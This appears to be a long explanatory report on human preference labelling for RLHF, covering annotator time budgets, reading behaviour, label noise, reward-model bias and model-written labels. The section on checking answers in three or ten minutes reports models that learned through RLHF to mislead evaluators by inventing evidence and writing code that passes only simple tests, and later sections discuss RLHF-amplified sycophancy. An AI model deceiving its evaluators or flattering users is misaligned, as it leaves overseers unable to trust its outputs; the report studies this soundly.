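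A preference label leaves almost none of these traces. The annotator pastes no text, and a click looks the same whether the annotator or a model made the choice. The labelling page can record that someone copied the two responses, but not that they photographed the screen. An audit would have to look for annotators whose choices match a particular model's unusually often, which would also flag some honest annotators who happen to agree with that model.

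## How time per judgement relates to label quality

Researchers can record how long an annotator takes over each choice and check whether quick labels tend to be worse. That wouldn't establish whether the same annotators would do better with more time, because people who work quickly may differ from people who work slowly, and easy items take less time than hard ones. Researchers have to set time limits themselves and compare the results to find out whether more time helps.

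### What a quick answer can mean

An annotator may choose quickly because one response is obviously better, because they skimmed both, or because they clicked without reading. They may choose slowly because they read carefully, found the pair difficult or were interrupted.

Suppose a project receives 100 answers that took less than 20 seconds each. Careful annotators gave 70 of them, all on easy pairs, and got 95% right. The other 30 came from people who guessed. Accuracy among the fast answers is then

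$$0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 81.5\%$$

If careful annotators get only 65% right on the difficult pairs that take them longer, a developer who discards every fast answer will keep the less accurate labels.

An annotator's total time may be a better guide to label quality than the time they spend on one item. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked annotations that an AI system had suggested. Those who spent longer on the whole task were more accurate and corrected more of the system's mistakes, although they also changed more annotations that were already right. But people spent an average of 55 seconds on an item whether they got it right or wrong, so the time spent on a single answer was almost useless for judging its quality.

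Even the link with total time doesn't show that slowing people down would help, since conscientious people may be both slower and more accurate. An extra minute is also unlikely to help someone who has misunderstood a rule. People fixed 82% of slips such as two confused digits, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the annotation rules.

### Response times in MultiPref

MultiPref records how long each annotator spent on each comparison. *ResponseRank* tested whether these times could show how strongly annotators preferred the response they chose. The idea comes from psychology research showing that people usually choose faster when they like one option much more than the other. In the drift-diffusion model, one standard explanation, people gather evidence until it favours one option by a certain amount, which happens sooner when their preference is stronger.

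The researchers assumed that the faster of two comparisons reflected the stronger preference. They applied this only to comparisons by the same annotator, because some people read faster than others, and only to texts of similar length. They trained a reward model to predict the annotator's choices and to give the faster comparison the larger gap in scores. On simulated choices and response times, this method matched ordinary training while using 61 to 83% of the data.

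The approach did not work with the real response times. The researchers had no direct measure of preference strength, so they used agreement among each item's four annotators instead. As expected, annotators were quicker on items that people agreed about, but only very slightly (the median within-annotator correlation between response time and agreement was −0.08). Response time depended much more on text length, with a median correlation of 0.47. Among texts of similar length, the correlation between time and agreement shrank to −0.05.

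A correlation of −0.05 is of little use for putting comparisons in order. If both quantities roughly follow a bell curve, the faster of two comparisons is the one with more agreement only

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin 0.05}{\pi} \approx 52\%$$

of the time.

The researchers trained 30 reward models with each signal and tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model gives the best response the highest score.

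| Signal of preference strength | Average score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 52.6 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
| Annotator's own statement (slight or clear preference) | 53.2 |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 |

On the benchmark, response time did no better than random order, and both did worse than ordinary training. On new MultiPref items, models trained with response times predicted people's choices slightly better than ordinary models (72.4% compared with 70.9%), but random order gave almost the same improvement (72.2%), so the times themselves contributed nothing measurable. Using agreement instead raised the benchmark score by three points, so the method could make use of a better signal.

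MultiPref's recorded times cover choosing between responses, stating how strong the preference was, judging the responses on separate criteria and justifying the answers. The time spent on the choice alone might correlate more strongly with agreement. The reported correlation measures agreement rather than accuracy, so it doesn't show how often quick labels were wrong.

### What annotators read before they choose

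Response time also doesn't show which parts of the text an annotator read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded this by blurring the text so that annotators had to move the mouse over words to reveal them. They paid 300 Prolific workers $3 each for a tutorial and ten comparisons. Three workers judged each of 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness half of Anthropic's data.

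People who disagreed with each other had read about 7% more slowly than people who agreed (338 milliseconds per word compared with 315). Difficult pairs may both slow people down and make them more likely to disagree, so this difference is no reason to think that reading slowly causes disagreement.

Annotators who used the extra time to reread a passage were more likely to agree with others, while those who went back and forth between the two responses were more likely to disagree, presumably because they couldn't decide. A project that records only the total time cannot distinguish useful rereading from indecision.

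De Langis and colleagues found that annotators often chose a response before reading to the end. The words they skipped were mostly near the ends of responses, especially the response they rejected. The study found no sign that people who read less disagreed more, so stopping early may do little harm in helpfulness comparisons, such as between two answers about beef patties.

Failing to read whole responses could matter much more when labelling for safety. If a response starts with general advice and ends with instructions for making a weapon, two annotators who stop halfway will agree that it is harmless. Someone checking their labels would find the agreement reassuring and might mistake their short times for efficiency. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of responses, which would give annotators a reason to read them.

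### Experiments with limits in seconds

The time-limit experiments closest to crowdsourced labelling come from research on search engines in which people judge whether a document is relevant to a topic. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, concluded that time limits improved these judgements and that quality was highest with 25 to 30 seconds per document.

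Maddalena's doctoral thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, describes the experiments in more detail. In the first, US and Indian crowdworkers made 3,200 judgements with no time limit. The median time was 13 seconds in both countries. Judgements that took between about 5 and 50 seconds matched expert labels better than faster or slower ones. Longer documents did not take longer to judge, which suggests that people were looking for signs of relevance rather than reading every word.

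In the second experiment, each worker judged eight documents that disappeared after a set time. The table uses Cohen's kappa to show how well the majority verdict of five workers matched expert labels on a four-level scale.

| Time limit | US workers | Indian workers |
|---|---|---|
| None (first experiment, different documents) | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 30 seconds | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 15 seconds | 0.52 | 0.43 |
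| 7 seconds | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3 seconds | 0.39 | 0.35 |

Cutting the limit from 30 seconds to 15 did not visibly reduce label quality. But every worker started with the 30-second documents and finished with the 3-second ones. By the time the limits became short, workers had practised on the same topic, which may have hidden some of the harm from hurrying. Maddalena chose this order so that people could get used to the task, but it means that readers can't use the table to separate the effect of time from the effect of practice. The first two experiments also used different topics, so the top row is not fairly comparable with the others.

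In *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, Rahbariasl (2018) gave people 15, 30 or 60 seconds to judge each document, and varied the order of the conditions between participants to control for order effects. Accuracy differed slightly between the time limits, but not significantly. People judged paragraph-long excerpts faster than full documents, and at least as well. For this kind of task, giving people excerpts may save more time than setting tighter time limits.

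Developers could also use the time they save to collect more labels. Suppose an annotator is right 70% of the time after 30 seconds. For the price of one 90-second label, a developer could buy three of these and take the majority, which would be right

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 78.4\%$$

of the time. The slower label would have to be more accurate than that to be worth buying. But the calculation assumes independent errors. If all three annotators run out of time before the same dangerous paragraph, they will all miss it, and taking a majority won't help.

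This is also the main reason to be cautious about applying the search experiments to safety. One of Rahbariasl's topics was bear attacks. A reader can often tell from a headline or a few words whether an article is about bears, but a subtly dangerous response to a medical question may contain no such clue.

### Checking an AI's answers in three or ten minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people the harder task of judging whether a model's answers were correct, using answers from before and after the model's RLHF training.

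Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions each for a question-answering task and a programming task. For question answering, they recruited 35 people on Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each evaluator saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. For programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests.

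The question-answering model was trained in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people who had judged arguments about the same kind of question. The other had learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

| Task | Limit | Wrong judgements, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
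| Questions, task-specific reward model | 3 minutes | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 3 minutes | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 10 minutes | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training hardly made the models more accurate, but people believed them more often. Evaluators were wrong more than half the time when they judged models trained with the task-specific reward model. The models had learned to make consistent arguments, to quote or invent evidence, and to write programs that passed the simple tests people tended to try.

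Lower effort does not explain why people made more mistakes after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after it, and they spent slightly longer on the programs after it (558 seconds, compared with 540 before).

The time limit can't explain the increase either, because it was the same before and after training. Wen and colleagues did not vary it, so their results don't show how many mistakes it caused. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,750 words. Reading one at 240 words a minute would take more than 15 minutes, but evaluators had only three, so they had to search for the relevant part or rely on the model's argument. The dataset's correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people who had time to read could answer the questions.

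Evaluators accepted many more wrong answers after training, even though the task-specific reward model imitated people who had judged arguments without a time limit. Giving labellers more time may therefore not be enough to prevent these errors.

These results also suggest that a fixed time budget can become inadequate as models change. Annotators given three minutes rejected 59% of the wrong answers before the models were trained with the task-specific reward model, but only 35% afterwards. The models were small and now look dated, and the tasks were not safety comparisons. But a project that sets its time budget using one model's responses should probably retest that budget when it switches to a more persuasive model.

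The most direct test for preference labelling would randomly assign annotators a limit of 90 seconds or five minutes per comparison, have both groups label the same safety comparisons, and check their labels against those of specialists with no time limit. The test should include long and short responses, because the effect of the time limit probably depends on response length.

### Practice and tiredness

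Annotators usually speed up as they work. In *Bias in the Loop*, people spent an average of 71 seconds on each of their first three items and 48 seconds on each of the rest. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of tweets, and the median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in the training batch to under 9 seconds by the sixth. People may speed up because they have learned the task, are tired and want to finish, or both.

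The tweet study found little sign that speed harmed the labels. The three annotators spent about as long on tweets they all agreed on as on tweets they all disagreed on. But in later batches, all three tended to give the same label to more tweets in a row, which could mean that they were paying less attention or that those batches contained more tweets of one kind. It is also hard to generalise from only three annotators.

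Maddalena's first experiment is a better test of how order affects judgements. Each document appeared equally often in each of the eight positions, so differences between early and late judgements can't be explained by some documents being harder. Maddalena concluded that the first two judgements were typically worse, probably because people were still learning. This holds for the US workers, whose kappa with the expert labels averaged 0.30 on the first two documents and 0.42 on the other six, but not for the Indian workers, who averaged 0.36 on the first two and 0.31 on the rest. Judging eight documents takes only a few minutes, so the experiment can't show much about tiredness after several hours.

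Tiredness might also change what annotators prefer. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that hours of stressful or disturbing work may shift people's judgements in a consistent direction. If many annotators work under the same conditions, their judgements may all shift the same way, and collecting more labels would not remove the bias.

Suppose annotators prefer the firmer of two refusals 60% of the time when they are fresh, but 45% of the time after hours of disturbing material. If a third of the labels come from tired annotators, the overall share is

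$$\frac{2}{3}\times 60\% + \frac{1}{3}\times 45\% = 55\%$$

The firmer refusal still wins, but its lead in Bradley-Terry score falls from about 0.41 to 0.20. A reward model trained on these labels would learn a preference only half as strong as that of fresh annotators.

These numbers are invented. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis, five testable predictions and a plan for an audit, but they don't measure the effect, so the paper is not evidence that such a shift occurs. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with less from preference ranking. Workers may move between these tasks, but public datasets usually leave out their breaks, workload and the material they saw earlier.

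Companies could test the idea by showing their annotators some pairs both early and late in a shift, in random order, and checking whether the later answers are only less consistent or also lean in one direction.

### What fits into 90 seconds

An annotator who reads 240 words a minute needs 30 seconds to read two 60-word responses once, and five minutes to read two 600-word responses. These times don't include reading the prompt, rereading, checking facts or choosing between the responses.

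| Two responses of | Reading time | Left from 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 60 words each | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
| 136 words each (the average for de Langis and colleagues) | 68 seconds | 22 seconds |
| 180 words each | 90 seconds | Nothing |
| 600 words each | 5 minutes | 3.5 minutes short |

Anthropic's red-teamers had at most about 90 seconds per comparison in a typical four-turn conversation. If the two model responses were as long as those that de Langis and colleagues sampled from Anthropic's helpfulness data, reading both would have left 22 seconds to choose one, write the next message and wait for the model. Many workers must have skimmed, unless the red-team responses were shorter. Someone labelling the helpfulness pairs who had not taken part in the conversation would also have to read the preceding messages, which averaged 84 words and would take another 21 seconds.

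The assumed reading speed could be too high. De Langis and colleagues tracked annotators who spent 315 to 338 milliseconds per word, or about 180 to 190 words a minute if that average includes skipped words. At 190 words a minute, reading two 600-word responses takes more than six minutes. But some annotators complained that using the mouse slowed them down, so their normal speed was probably higher.

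An annotator who has 90 seconds to compare two 600-word responses can read 30% of the text, or the first 180 words of each. That could be enough to pick the better response if its quality is obvious from the start, but not to know whether the remaining 420 words of each contain anything dangerous.

### Which safety judgements suit a short budget

None of these experiments put a time limit on safety comparisons, so the following is inference from the reading-time calculation and from other tasks.

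Ninety seconds is probably enough when the responses are short and the harm is obvious from the text. An annotator can quickly see that one response contains a slur and the other doesn't, or that one refuses to help with a burglary and the other explains how to pick the lock. The search experiments partly support this, since people often recognised relevance in 15 seconds.

A quick judgement is probably enough when two short refusals differ only in tone, because an annotator who has read both has all the relevant information.

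Annotators need more time to judge long responses, harm that depends on a detail, and claims that need checking. An annotator comparing two 600-word answers about a child's medicine has to find the dose in each, work out whether it suits the child's weight, and perhaps look it up. Extra time helps with this but doesn't replace medical knowledge. Code that might contain a security flaw also needs careful reading, as does a long reply to someone in distress that starts sympathetically and ends with bad advice. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that hurried people may accept a confident but wrong answer to questions like these.

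A project could therefore set the time budget by the length and type of item. The instructions to annotators in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision* (2026), for example, put the typical time at two to five minutes per item, depending on length and complexity. A simple rule would be

$$T = \frac{W}{4} + C$$

where $T$ is the budget in seconds, $W$ is the number of words to read and $C$ is the time for checking and choosing. With 30 seconds for $C$, two 60-word responses need one minute and two 600-word responses need five and a half. A claim that has to be looked up might add several minutes more.

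Pay per item would have to vary in the same way. A flat 37.5 cents a pair comes to $15 an hour if each pair takes 90 seconds, but about $4.09 an hour if each takes five and a half minutes.

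## What label quality does to the trained model

Labelling errors affect an assistant through the reward model. Random errors shrink the differences between the reward model's scores, and developers can partly make up for this by collecting more labels. Systematic errors, such as a habit of choosing the longer answer, train the reward model towards the wrong target, and collecting more labels with the same bias makes it learn that target more precisely.

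### How errors get into the reward

Developers fit a reward model by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly its scores match the labels. If $r_w$ is the score of the chosen response and $r_l$ the score of the rejected one, the Bradley-Terry loss for that pair is

$$L = -\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}}$$

Each label therefore raises the chosen response's score relative to the other, and a wrong label does the same for the wrong response. Suppose people prefer A with probability $p$, and random mistakes flip a share $\eta$ of the labels. The labels then favour A with probability

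$$q = (1-\eta)p + \eta(1-p)$$

and the average loss is lowest when the score gap is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive this relationship for reward models and an equivalent one for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant on the pairs directly.

If the true reward gap between responses A and B is 2, people choose A 88% of the time. Flipping 20% of the labels reduces A's share to 73% and the learned gap to about 1. Flipping 40% reduces them to 58% and 0.3. But most labels still favour A at any flip rate below half, so a reward model can still rank responses correctly after learning from poor labels.

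For close pairs, the information in each label is proportional to $(1-2\eta)^2$, where $\eta$ is the fraction of labels flipped, so a developer needs 2.8 times as many labels to make up for 20% flips and 25 times as many for 40%.

Flipped labels also limit how low a response's score can fall. With 20% of labels flipped, a response that nobody would choose still wins a fifth of its comparisons, so its score can't fall more than 1.39 below its rival's. A merely clumsy response, which people would reject 88% of the time, ends up about 1 below. Because the two scores are so close, the reward model has trouble learning that the first response is far worse than the second.

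Errors that lean one way mainly create a false gap in scores rather than shrink the real one. If annotators pick the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time, longer responses score 0.41 higher. Training can then exaggerate this preference for length. In the standard description of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is its score and $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. If half the responses are long before training, 60% are long afterwards when $\beta$ is 1, and 88% when $\beta$ is 5.

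### Agreement, jargon and good openings

The best-studied bias is sycophancy, a tendency to endorse what the user already believes. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took factual questions in which the user favours a wrong answer and generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, public reward models scored the agreeing responses higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

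The reward models were already trained, so the experiment can't show how much of this tilt came from annotators. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the tilt is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, because people who share the user's misconception will prefer responses that confirm it. Anthropic's crowdworkers labelled their own conversations, while OpenAI's labellers mostly judged responses to customers' requests, but nobody seems to have compared the two arrangements directly.

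Random errors can make a lean worse. Imagine that nine in ten agreeable answers are mild flattery, which annotators prefer to a correction 60% of the time, and one in ten endorses something dangerous, which they prefer 1% of the time. The average score gap between agreeing and correcting is

$$0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.60 \approx -0.09$$

so corrections score higher. With 20% random flips, the strong preference shrinks far more than the mild one, and the average becomes

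$$0.9 \times 0.24 - 0.1 \times 1.35 \approx +0.08$$

which favours agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that when preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, the sign of this average determines whether light training makes an assistant more sycophantic. Careless labelling that has nothing to do with flattery could therefore tip a model towards it.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the data behind four reward models. When only one response used a list or similar structure, the labels favoured it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they favoured it 54.4% of the time. The researchers then rewrote responses to change one feature at a time and compared the models' choices with the majority view of three people. The models contradicted the majority more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the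 time on structure. They may therefore have learned a real human preference for lists, but they seem to have exaggerated the labels' small lean towards jargon.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also warns of prefix bias, where the start of a response has too much influence on the choice. Annotators who stop reading halfway would introduce this bias, and a reward model trained on their labels would learn to score responses higher for a good opening.

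### Experiments with flipped labels

Researchers usually study label errors by flipping some labels in an existing dataset and training on the result. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) measured how often a reward model trained this way picked the right response. Wang and colleagues measured how often GPT-5 preferred the trained model's response to one from the same model before preference training. They used the reward model to pick the best of 20 responses, and separately trained assistants with DPO. The table shows results for ordinary training of Llama models with about 3 billion parameters.

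| Study and data | Measure | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Two Minds*, Anthropic's data | Accuracy on held-out labels | 68.1% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| *Two Minds*, UltraFeedback | Accuracy on held-out labels | 72.6% | 67.3% | 62.6% |
| *Two Minds*, Skywork | Accuracy on RewardBench | 83.9% | 69.4% | 60.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, Anthropic's data | Win rate, best of 20 | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
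| Wang and colleagues, Anthropic's data | Win rate, DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, summaries | Win rate, best of 20 | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, summaries | Win rate, DPO | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |

The labels contain errors even before any are deliberately flipped. If the original labels were right 73% of the time, flipping 20% of them leaves 64% right, and flipping 40% leaves 55%. Because these experiments only make mediocre labels worse, they can't show directly what a developer would gain by paying for better ones.

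When 40% of labels were flipped in these tests, DPO lost about 16 points and best-of-20 selection lost about 10. But with a smaller Qwen model on Anthropic's data, the order reversed, with DPO losing 17 points and best-of-20 losing 20. Choosing among 20 responses also optimises less strongly than full reinforcement learning does, so we can't tell from the table which training method tolerates label errors better.

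In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) started with cleaner labels by treating a large reward model's judgements as correct, then flipped some of them to add errors. When the error rate was below 30%, raising it by ten percentage points lowered DPO's win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model slightly at 45% errors but made it worse at 50%. On this curve, cutting errors from 27% to 18% would gain a developer less than nine points of win rate. The model was small and old by current standards, so the shape of the curve is more useful than the exact numbers.

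Wrong labels can damage a reward model without lowering its accuracy much. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) trained two sizes of reward model on Anthropic's data. Flipping 10% of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, but flipping 16% halved the average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses in the smaller model, and flipping 33% halved it in the larger one. With less to learn from the labels, the smaller model also relied more on response length, whose correlation with reward rose from 0.16 to 0.29 as flips increased to 30%.

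Wu then used the damaged reward models to choose among up to 64 responses. With half the labels flipped, the chosen responses scored no better than random picks on the undamaged model. The damaged model's own scores still rose as the number of responses grew, so a developer watching those scores would have thought the process was working. Wu also mentions a scoring bug in the UltraFeedback dataset that people found only by inspecting the data months after release. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

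Asking annotators to explain their choices may not catch mistakes either. In the same paper, 50 Prolific workers sometimes had to justify a choice while looking at the response they had rejected. They failed to notice this in 91% of 200 trials.

Errors matter more on some pairs than on others, though it is hard to say which. Wu found that reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Reversing every close pair overstates the harm from ordinary annotators, who would guess on those pairs and get about half of them right. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports almost the opposite, that reversing the 20% of pairs with the weakest preferences improved the reward model. Many of those labels were probably wrong, so reversing them corrected them.

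Models seem to judge safety fairly well even when trained on noisy labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which trained on graded preferences, replaced half the labels with random ones, a milder change than flipping half because a random label is often correct. Average accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. Accuracy on the benchmark's safety questions stayed at 74% or higher under every kind of noise except entirely random labels. But benchmark safety questions tend to have clear answers, and noise might reduce accuracy more when the choice is between two cautious replies to a suicidal user.

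Changing the training algorithm can partly compensate for poor labels. Wang and colleagues changed the loss to allow for a certain share of wrong labels and to give little weight to any label that strongly contradicts the rest. With 40% of labels flipped, their version of DPO won 85.6% of comparisons on Anthropic's data, about the same as ordinary DPO with no added flips.

The correction for label errors assumes that every pair has one right answer and counts disagreement as error. If 73% of people sincerely prefer a franker reply and the loss is set for a 20% error rate, the model learns an 88% preference. If the rate is set at 27% or higher, the model learns a 100% preference. This helps on factual questions such as drug doses, but on questions of value it shrinks or removes a sincere minority view.

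### Why early projects got away with noisy labels

Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers only 63% of the time, but the reward models trained on their labels were still good enough to improve the assistant. In OpenAI's early summarisation project, dropping low-confidence labels generally didn't help.

Both results make sense if most errors were random. Pooling many labels reduces such errors, and a low-confidence label may correctly record that two responses are about equally good. Dropping those labels removes that information from the reward model's training data. Filtering can still help when the low-confidence labels are mostly wrong, and Gao and colleagues found that it did for some types of noise.

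Later work shows that a small dataset can beat a large one. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) found that 10,000 examples from a Peking University safety dataset produced a better reward model for safety questions than 140,000 examples from Anthropic's. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, released in 2024, has only about 10,000 pairs, and at least three people rated each response. A reward model trained on it scored 92.0% on RewardBench, the best result at the time.

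Neither case isolates the effect of careful labelling. The Peking University data was also more relevant to the test, and NVIDIA's best reward model had 340 billion parameters. The Skywork row in the table is better evidence because only the labels changed. With its original labels, this carefully selected collection produced a much better reward model than UltraFeedback did. When 20% of the labels in both datasets were flipped, Skywork lost that lead despite having the same prompts and responses as before, and its model scored 69.4% on RewardBench compared with 70.2% for UltraFeedback's.

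Shen and colleagues also flipped 30% of the labels in four datasets and found that reward models kept between 79 and 95% of their accuracy. These figures are less reassuring than they seem, because random guessing would be right half the time, which is about 70% of an accuracy of 72%.

### Three labels, three items or one better annotator

A developer with money for more labels can label more items, label each item several times, or hire better annotators. Take annotators who are each right 73% of the time, the figure that 61% agreement implies under generous assumptions. If their errors are independent, the majority of three is right

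$$0.73^3 + 3 \times 0.73^2 \times 0.27 \approx 82\%$$

of the time. At 50 cents a label, $30,000 buys 60,000 items with one label each, of which 43,800 are right, or 20,000 items with three, of which 16,400 are right.

A label that is right with probability $p$ carries information in proportion to $(2p-1)^2$, the same quantity as before with $p = 1-\eta$. This gives a rough exchange rate:

| What the price of three labels buys | Accuracy | Information, in single labels |
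|---|---|---|
| Three items, one label each | 73% | 3.0 |
| One item, majority of three | 82% | 1.9 |
| 1.25 items, two labels each and a third if they differ | 82% | 2.4 |
| One item, one annotator at triple the price | 90% needed | 3.0 |

If new items are free, it is better to spend a fixed budget on labelling more items than on labelling each item three times. But new items often cost money, because someone may have to write the prompt or hold a conversation with the model. Once producing an item costs more than about 1.1 times as much as a label, taking the majority of three labels is the better use of the budget. That threshold falls to half the cost of a label if the third annotator labels only the items on which the first two disagree. Repeated labelling therefore suits red-team conversations better than prompts that a company already has from its users.

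An annotator who costs three times as much must be right about 90% of the time to match three cheaper labels on separate items, or 82% of the time to match a majority vote of three cheaper labels on the same item. One who costs twice as much must be right about 83% of the time to match two cheaper labels on separate items. Few people reach 90% on close preferences, where there may be no right answer. A physician might reach it on a question about a drug dose. Three crowdworkers could all make the same mistake on that question, and then the table's assumption of independent errors would fail.

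Research supports parts of this arithmetic. Shen and colleagues report that doubling the data raised accuracy by an average of 2.4 to 4.7% on the Peking University dataset, and that OpenAI's summarisation researchers had estimated 1.1% for theirs. Tripling is about 1.6 doublings, so it would add roughly 4 to 7% on the Peking University dataset and under 2% on OpenAI's. On RewardBench, larger datasets often brought no improvement. Tripling the number of items doesn't triple the information if the new items resemble the old ones, so extra labels on existing items are more attractive than the table suggests.

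Taking the majority label also discards whether the annotators agreed. Three such annotators are right 95% of the time when they agree, but when they split two to one, the majority is right only 73% of the time, no better than a single label. A developer can keep the split and train the reward model to put a larger gap between the scores of the two responses when the annotators were unanimous. This method improved the reward models in the MultiPref experiments.

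Some annotators' votes should also count more than others'. Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time. Their majority is right 79% of the time, so the developer would do better to follow the first annotator alone. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) estimated each annotator's reliability from patterns of agreement, without using known correct answers, and weighted the votes accordingly. In most cases this beat a simple majority, especially when annotators differed a lot in accuracy. But the annotators were simulated, the tasks involved simulated robots, and the crowds had 7 to 15 members, far more than developers can afford per item for most preference datasets.

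### Sending people only the hard items

Developers can also have a model label the easy items and reserve human effort for the rest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the cost of a preference label at $1 to more than $10 from a human and less than one cent from a model.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels for a whole dataset. Where the reward model's scores fitted those labels badly, the paper replaced many of them with human labels, and it automatically reversed the ones that the reward model contradicted most strongly. After several rounds, the final reward model relabelled the full dataset for DPO.

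| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, Anthropic's data | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random items | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on hard items | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The mixed datasets needed human labels on only 6% of Anthropic's items and 7% of the summaries. Without any human labels, the reward model barely improved over five rounds of the process, so the human labels contributed something.

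The saving is probably smaller in practice. The "human" labels came from the existing datasets, and Xu and colleagues had first reversed 20 to 25% of them to agree with a model. The reversals made the labels easier for another model to predict than raw human choices would be. They also help explain why the reward model reached about 90% accuracy on Anthropic's data, where the ordinary reward model in *Two Minds Better Than One* reached 68%.

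Even so, using a model for most of the labelling leaves much more money for each human label. At $1.30 a label, 100,000 human labels cost $130,000. Labelling everything with a model at one cent a label and relabelling 6% by hand costs $8,800. A developer who kept the original budget could spend $21.50 on each human label, enough to pay for five minutes of a specialist's time at about $258 an hour.

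Annotators would see mostly close or confusing pairs, so a project that dismisses people for low agreement would have to change its rules. Each mistake would also have more effect on the trained model. In some of their experiments, Xu and colleagues repeated every human label four times in the training data so that the model's labels would not outweigh the human ones.

People would rarely see the pairs on which the model is confidently wrong, because the method looks for labels that clash with the general pattern, and a consistent bias is itself the general pattern. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the confident labels, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, that is fewer than 100 checks, which would reveal a gross misunderstanding but could easily miss that the model misjudges one kind of medical advice.

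### Model-written labels for harmlessness

In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, an early attempt to fully replace human labels for harmlessness. A model compared responses using written principles to produce the harmlessness labels, while people continued to supply the helpfulness labels. This method spares workers from reading disturbing material and lets the developer change a principle without retraining annotators.

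*Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision* tested a more automated version on four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The researchers first removed the models' existing safety training. One set of models then wrote attacks aimed at each target model's current weaknesses, and another set scored its responses for safety and helpfulness. These scores determined which response in each pair was preferred. The resulting assistants were 17.1% safer on attack prompts than assistants trained on about 70,000 examples from a human-labelled Peking University dataset, and 12.3% safer on a broader benchmark. They needed as little as an eleventh of the data.

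The comparison doesn't show that the model-written labels were more accurate, because the automated system also chose new prompts to suit each target, while the human-labelled dataset was fixed. Well-chosen prompts could explain much of the gain. Another model judged the results, so any blind spot it shared with the models that scored the training data would go undetected.

*Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compared human and model-written preference data at equal cost, with human labels estimated at $1.30 each. Synthetic data performed better on small budgets. As spending grew, human data caught up on helpfulness but not on summarisation. This pattern held for human label costs from $1.00 to $1.60. The study didn't test harmlessness. Specialist labels at $10 each would need a much larger budget to catch up, unless they were also much more accurate.

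This pattern may arise because the two sources make different errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes human preference data as high in noise but low in bias, and model-written data as low in noise but high in bias. More money reduces noise but not bias, so a larger budget improves human labels more. Human data is only relatively low in bias, however, because annotators favour length, flattery and good openings.

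### What people still label in 2026

By 2026, developers could buy a hundred or more model-written labels for the price of one human label, but they still paid people. OpenAI's contractors lost their jobs for letting AI do their work, which suggests the company didn't think a model's answers were just as good for that purpose. Much of the better-paid work has moved from choosing between responses to writing the criteria that models apply. People also label items on which models are unreliable, and supply preferences when the aim is to learn what people want.

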